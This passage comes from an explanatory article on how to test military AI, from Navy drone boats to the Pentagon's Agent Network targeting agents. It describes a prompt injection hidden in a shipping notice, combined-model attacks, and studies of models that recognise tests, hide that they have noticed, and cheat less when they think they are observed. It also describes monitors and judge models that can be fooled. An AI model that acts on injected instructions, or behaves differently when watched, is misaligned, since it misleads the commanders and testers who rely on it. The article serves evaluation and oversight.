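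Fielding a partly finished system is much harder to justify when it is a weapon that picks its own targets near civilians. A recogniser that mistakes one fishing boat in 10,000 for a warship has a 99 per cent chance of making no such mistake in its first 100 encounters with fishing boats, so a short deployment would probably look like a success. The crew may record the eventual mistake as a hit. Anduril's 85 per cent would have to be interpreted differently for such a weapon, because the value of a partly finished weapon depends on what it does in the remaining cases. A boat that stops and waits for instructions may be acceptable on open water, but not in a busy shipping lane.

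The same boat may need more or less testing before use, depending on its task. The Navy could reasonably send an unarmed GARC to watch an empty stretch of sea while engineers were still improving its software, provided that the crew could stop it and the boat sent back its recordings before it could be sunk. The Navy needs a reliable lock on the engine before towing the boat out through a marina, and evidence about which vessels it will attack before arming it.

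## AI agents in command and control

The software on the Navy's boats only had to steer them, but the Pentagon now also wants AI to help commanders decide what their forces should do. On 25 June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options, including possible targets, within seconds. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, works towards a goal in many steps and chooses which tools to use.

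The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced its Agent Network project in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on work by Palantir, whose technology underlies the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI.

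The Department of War promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but does not describe the tests. Its 2024 manual on testing AI excludes generative models, which such agents usually run on. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

According to the Pentagon, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The agents could still greatly influence a commander's decisions. If they find 40 possible courses of action and show a commander three, the commander can choose well only if the three include a good one. Testers therefore also need to examine the 37 that the agents left out.

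### How an agent differs from a recogniser

The patrol drone's detector receives an image and returns a label. Testers can store the image, run it through a new version of the detector and compare the two labels. Now suppose an officer asks an agent to track shipping in a strait. The agent queries a coastal radar, finds a gap in its coverage, requests drone images of the gap, reads a port's list of arrivals and saves a note for the next watch. A different radar result would have led to different queries, so testers cannot write down all the agent's inputs in advance.

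The cause of a bad result is also harder to find. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, an August 2026 study by Ulysse Richard and five colleagues, includes a similar maritime scenario. If testers compare clear weather with fog, the agent may rely on drone images in one case and on allied reports in the other. Errors in the fog could come from the weather or from the reports. The agent also identifies the gaps in its picture, so its account of how complete the picture is will leave out any gap it has missed.

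A language model may follow instructions that it finds in a document. An enemy could publish a shipping notice with a hidden instruction to leave one vessel out of the operational picture. Checking that the notice has the right format would not catch this.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on, and found eight that hold less well for AI agents.

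| Established tests assume that | With an agent |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can stand for many | The agent combines its tools into new actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its sources as it works |
| The list of connected systems is fixed | New tools and other agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Each step depends on the one before, and memory can link trials |
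| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a new software release |
| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that did not exist during testing |
| An operator can follow the system and step in | The agent may work faster than the operator can follow |

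Some of these assumptions were already doubtful for ordinary machine learning. The study's more original point is that an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them, can fail even when the claims and the evidence are each acceptable on their own. An army might claim that an agent gives sound advice and cite 500 successful exercises as evidence, but the exercises may not support the claim, because the agent in the field has different tools, sources and memories from the one in the exercises.

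Groups of agents can fail in combination, as the separately developed products in the Navy's boats did. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

The study is a review and an argument. It did not test an agent, and it inferred most of the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and of test methods. Its interviewees were found through personal contacts, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The table is therefore a good checklist for Agent Network, but it does not show how much each weakness would distort a particular test result.

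### Two reassignments that look alike

In another of the study's scenarios, an agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. A second reassigns the unit screening the attacking force an hour before the main attack starts. That unit watches for the enemy and protects the force, which would lose its screen when it is most vulnerable.

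Testers often save work by equivalence partitioning, which means grouping cases they expect the system to handle in the same way and trying one from each group. An AI agent might make two proposals, one to reassign a maintenance unit, which is harmless, and one to reassign another unit, which is dangerous. A tester who groups proposals by form would put both in the same class. If the tester then tries only the maintenance proposal, they would pass the whole class without testing the dangerous one. A larger random sample could still miss the dangerous proposal if such proposals are rare.

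Testers could separate these two proposals by splitting the class by the unit's role and the time left before the attack. But reassignments can also be harmful in combination. Moving either the screening unit or the reserve ready to replace it may be harmless while the other stays in place, but moving both exposes the attack. If 30 units could each move to any of five other tasks, there would be 150 single moves, 10,875 pairs of moves and 507,500 sets of three.

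Grouping sequences of moves by consequence would work better here. One class could contain every sequence that leaves the main attack without a screen, whatever the individual moves look like. An automated search could look for such sequences, and software could check each result against the plan. Someone must first write down that the attack needs a screen and who may remove it, because a list of units and data feeds does not contain that information. An agent whose tools can issue the order to remove the screen may be able to do so without permission.

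The agent in the scenario only makes proposals, so an officer could reject the dangerous one. But an officer who has approved hundreds of sound proposals may have stopped checking them, much as the Patriot crews accepted the computer's labels.

### How variation grows along a chain of steps

Richard and colleagues also describe two staffs who give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. A language model's output can vary from run to run, and each step of an agent's work builds on the output of the previous one, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan.

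Suppose an agent begins by choosing between a new report and an old one about a bridge. (The figures are invented.) It uses the new report in 90 per cent of runs, and 98 per cent of the resulting plans are sound. In the other 10 per cent it uses the old report, and only 30 per cent of those plans are sound. Overall, the share of sound plans is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 30% = 91.2%

Four in five of the unsound plans result from choosing the old report. Testers who start each trial with the new report already loaded would measure 98 per cent. Testers who read only the finished plans would get the right total but might never discover the cause, which they could find in a record of every step.

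Memory also affects how much repeated trials can prove. Under the zero-failure rule, 299 passes in a row exclude a failure rate of one in 100, but only if the trials are independent. An agent that keeps its memory can carry a mistake from one trial into all the later ones. Testers can solve this problem by wiping the memory before each trial, but their results then describe an agent that has just entered service and has no memory of earlier tasks.

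Variation between runs can also hide the effect of an update. Suppose one version of an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs and the next in 85 per cent. With 50 runs of each, chance typically moves the measured difference by about eight percentage points, which is more than the real improvement of five. Testers would need about 440 runs of each version to reduce the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference to five points. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

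### Test evidence that ages without an update

Armed forces usually retest software when its version changes. An agent with a memory can change while its version number stays the same.

Suppose that on Monday the maritime agent sees an unidentified boat near some nets and saves the note "fishing boat". On Tuesday a new officer takes over the watch and inherits the note, which does not show that the agent was guessing. On Wednesday the agent gives less attention to two other boats because they are travelling with the "fishing boat". The rules do not require a new test because the software is still the approved version, even though the agent now relies on a note that was not in its memory when it was tested.

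Freezing the agent's memory would keep it in its tested state, but would also stop it from passing an up-to-date picture from one watch to the next. Correcting the memory is difficult because other agents may have copied the error. If three of them have copied the mistaken label "fishing boat" into their own summaries, the error will remain there after the original note is deleted, and officers may act on it before anyone finds every copy.

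Testers can measure how much an agent's memory affects its behavior. They give the agent the same task with its full memory, with an empty memory, and with a single note removed, and repeat each version enough times to account for chance. If the two other boats get more attention only when the "fishing boat" note is missing, the testers have found the cause. They must still decide how much change should invalidate the earlier tests. Richard and colleagues list this question among the main unresolved issues.

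### Models that recognise a test

On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report on how easily overseers can catch an AI agent that does something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers do this are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

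A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it can recognise a test without behaving differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the second distinction and argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 provides little information about how far recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

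Two recent experiments measured such changes. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

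The other experiment used a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative. The added line also revealed what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test, so the result conflicts with Hsu and Arnesen less than it first appears to.

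A military test could therefore make an agent look better or worse than it would be in the field. If an agent cheated in 34 per cent of real tasks and 7 per cent of tests, the tests would understate its rate of cheating by about four fifths. An agent could also do worse in an exercise if it treated the exercise as a test of speed and skipped a check it would make on a real mission.

The British findings are a good reason to check any command agent built on a recent language model, although they do not show that either has happened in a military test or that Agent Network's models would respond in the same way. The check is worthwhile because military exercises are easy to recognise. They often use invented countries and tidy data, and staffs mark exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. The findings have little bearing on the patrol drone's detector, which only labels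 images.

Testers could run the same scenario several times with different stated purposes and see whether the agent's choices change. They could also run the agent on live data without passing its advice to commanders, and compare its choices with those it made in exercises. Searching its written output for mentions of a test would not be enough, because an agent may recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier testing by the British institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

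The opposite mistake also occurs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that real people were part of a simulation.

### Outdated data and the strike on Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's November article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Palantir's Maven system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

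The role of AI in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. It is not yet clear from the public record whether better testing of the software would have prevented the strike.

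If outdated intelligence was a cause, however, many ordinary tests would have missed the problem. Suppose a hypothetical database lists 1,000 sites as military, but 20 have since changed to civilian use. Software that works perfectly according to its data would propose all the sites listed as military, including those 20.

| Data the software receives | Data used to mark its answers | Wrong targets found |
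|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 0 |
| Outdated | The same outdated data | 0 |
| Outdated | Current | 20 |

With current data, the software correctly proposes only the 980 sites that are still military. If the testers take both the inputs and the answer key from the old database, it proposes all 1,000 sites and still gets a perfect score. The testers find the 20 errors only if they give the software old data and check its answers against an independent, up-to-date source.

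A realistic scenario would therefore include some old entries and newer images that contradict them. Testers could check whether the system shows the date of its information and looks for anything more recent, and whether an analyst's warning reaches the officer who approves the strike. They would also need to run the scenario at wartime speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, although several teams may work at once and may have checked many of the targets beforehand. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

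### Narrower claims with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They derive ten narrower claims that an army could support if the methods for testing them mature. Part of an assurance case for the agent that reassigns units might look like this (the claims and numbers are invented):

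| Claim | Evidence | Evidence expires when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes moves only for one division's support units | Attempts to provoke other proposals, and a rule that blocks them | Someone adds a tool, a data source or a unit |
| It checks a unit's current task before proposing a move | A record of every step in 500 trials | The model or its instructions change |
| From the same starting point, it makes the same first choice in at least 90% of runs | 100 runs in each of 20 situations | 30 days have passed, or its choices move away from those of the approved version |

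The claim about support units defines a mission envelope, which is the agent's role and the conditions in which the army trusts it. The idea comes from the operating domains of self-driving cars. This envelope would exclude the screening unit, so the army would not have to prove that the agent understands when an attack needs a screen. If the agent proves useful, the army may be tempted to give it a wider role than the one it tested.

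Software can enforce part of the envelope by checking each command before a tool carries it out, much as the safety monitor on the X-62A checks an AI pilot's commands. It can block any proposal for a unit outside the approved list, but it cannot check in the same way whether a proposal serves the commander's intent, because nobody has written that intent as a precise rule.

To support the claim that an agent checks current tasks, testers have to judge its whole sequence of actions. An agent that never looks up a unit's task may still propose a good move by luck and pass a test that considers only the final answer. Reading every step of 500 trials takes people a long time, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that rewording the marking instructions can change such a judge's verdict. In another experiment, altering an agent's written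 reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using these judges to find cases for closer review, not to certify a system.

#### Monitoring in use

Some evidence can be gathered only once the agent is in use. One proposed method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and memory that the testers approved, and give it a sample of the live inputs that the agent in the field receives. In another invented example, two frozen copies disagree with each other on 10 of 200 questions by chance alone. The agent in the field disagrees with a frozen copy on 12 questions in its first week and on 50 in its sixth. The first result is close to ordinary variation, but the second should be investigated.

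An investigation into disagreements between the fielded agent and its frozen copy may find nothing wrong. The fielded agent may have new information that the frozen copy lacks, such as a report that the enemy destroyed a bridge. Officers have to examine the reasons for the disagreements, because a sensible change of priorities can look the same as a misreading of the commander's intent.

A fixed copy is still useful because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline. If the alarm sounds only when the error rate rises by more than five percentage points in a week, an agent whose error rate rises by three points every week can get 30 points worse in ten weeks without triggering it.

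The US Army already monitors software in a command platform it is developing. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that during recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. An agent that gave slightly worse advice each week would be harder to catch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often use one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning, but its findings suggest that this is becoming less dependable.

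#### When the evidence runs out

The remaining proposal is that test evidence should expire on a set date or after any of a list of events, and that a named person should be responsible for what is still uncertain. Richard and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where regulators also deal with systems that change in service. American medical device regulators, for example, can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. An army could likewise pre-approve routine additions to an agent's data, but require new tests before the agent receives a new tool.

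An expiry date forces a decision that might otherwise never be made, but the 30 days in the example are arbitrary. An agent in a quiet headquarters might change little in that time, while new and unreliable reports could fill the memory of one in a major battle within a day. The evidence could also expire during an operation, when nobody has time to repeat 2,000 runs. The army would need to decide beforehand whether the agent then stops, continues with a smaller role, or stays in use because a named commander has accepted the risk.
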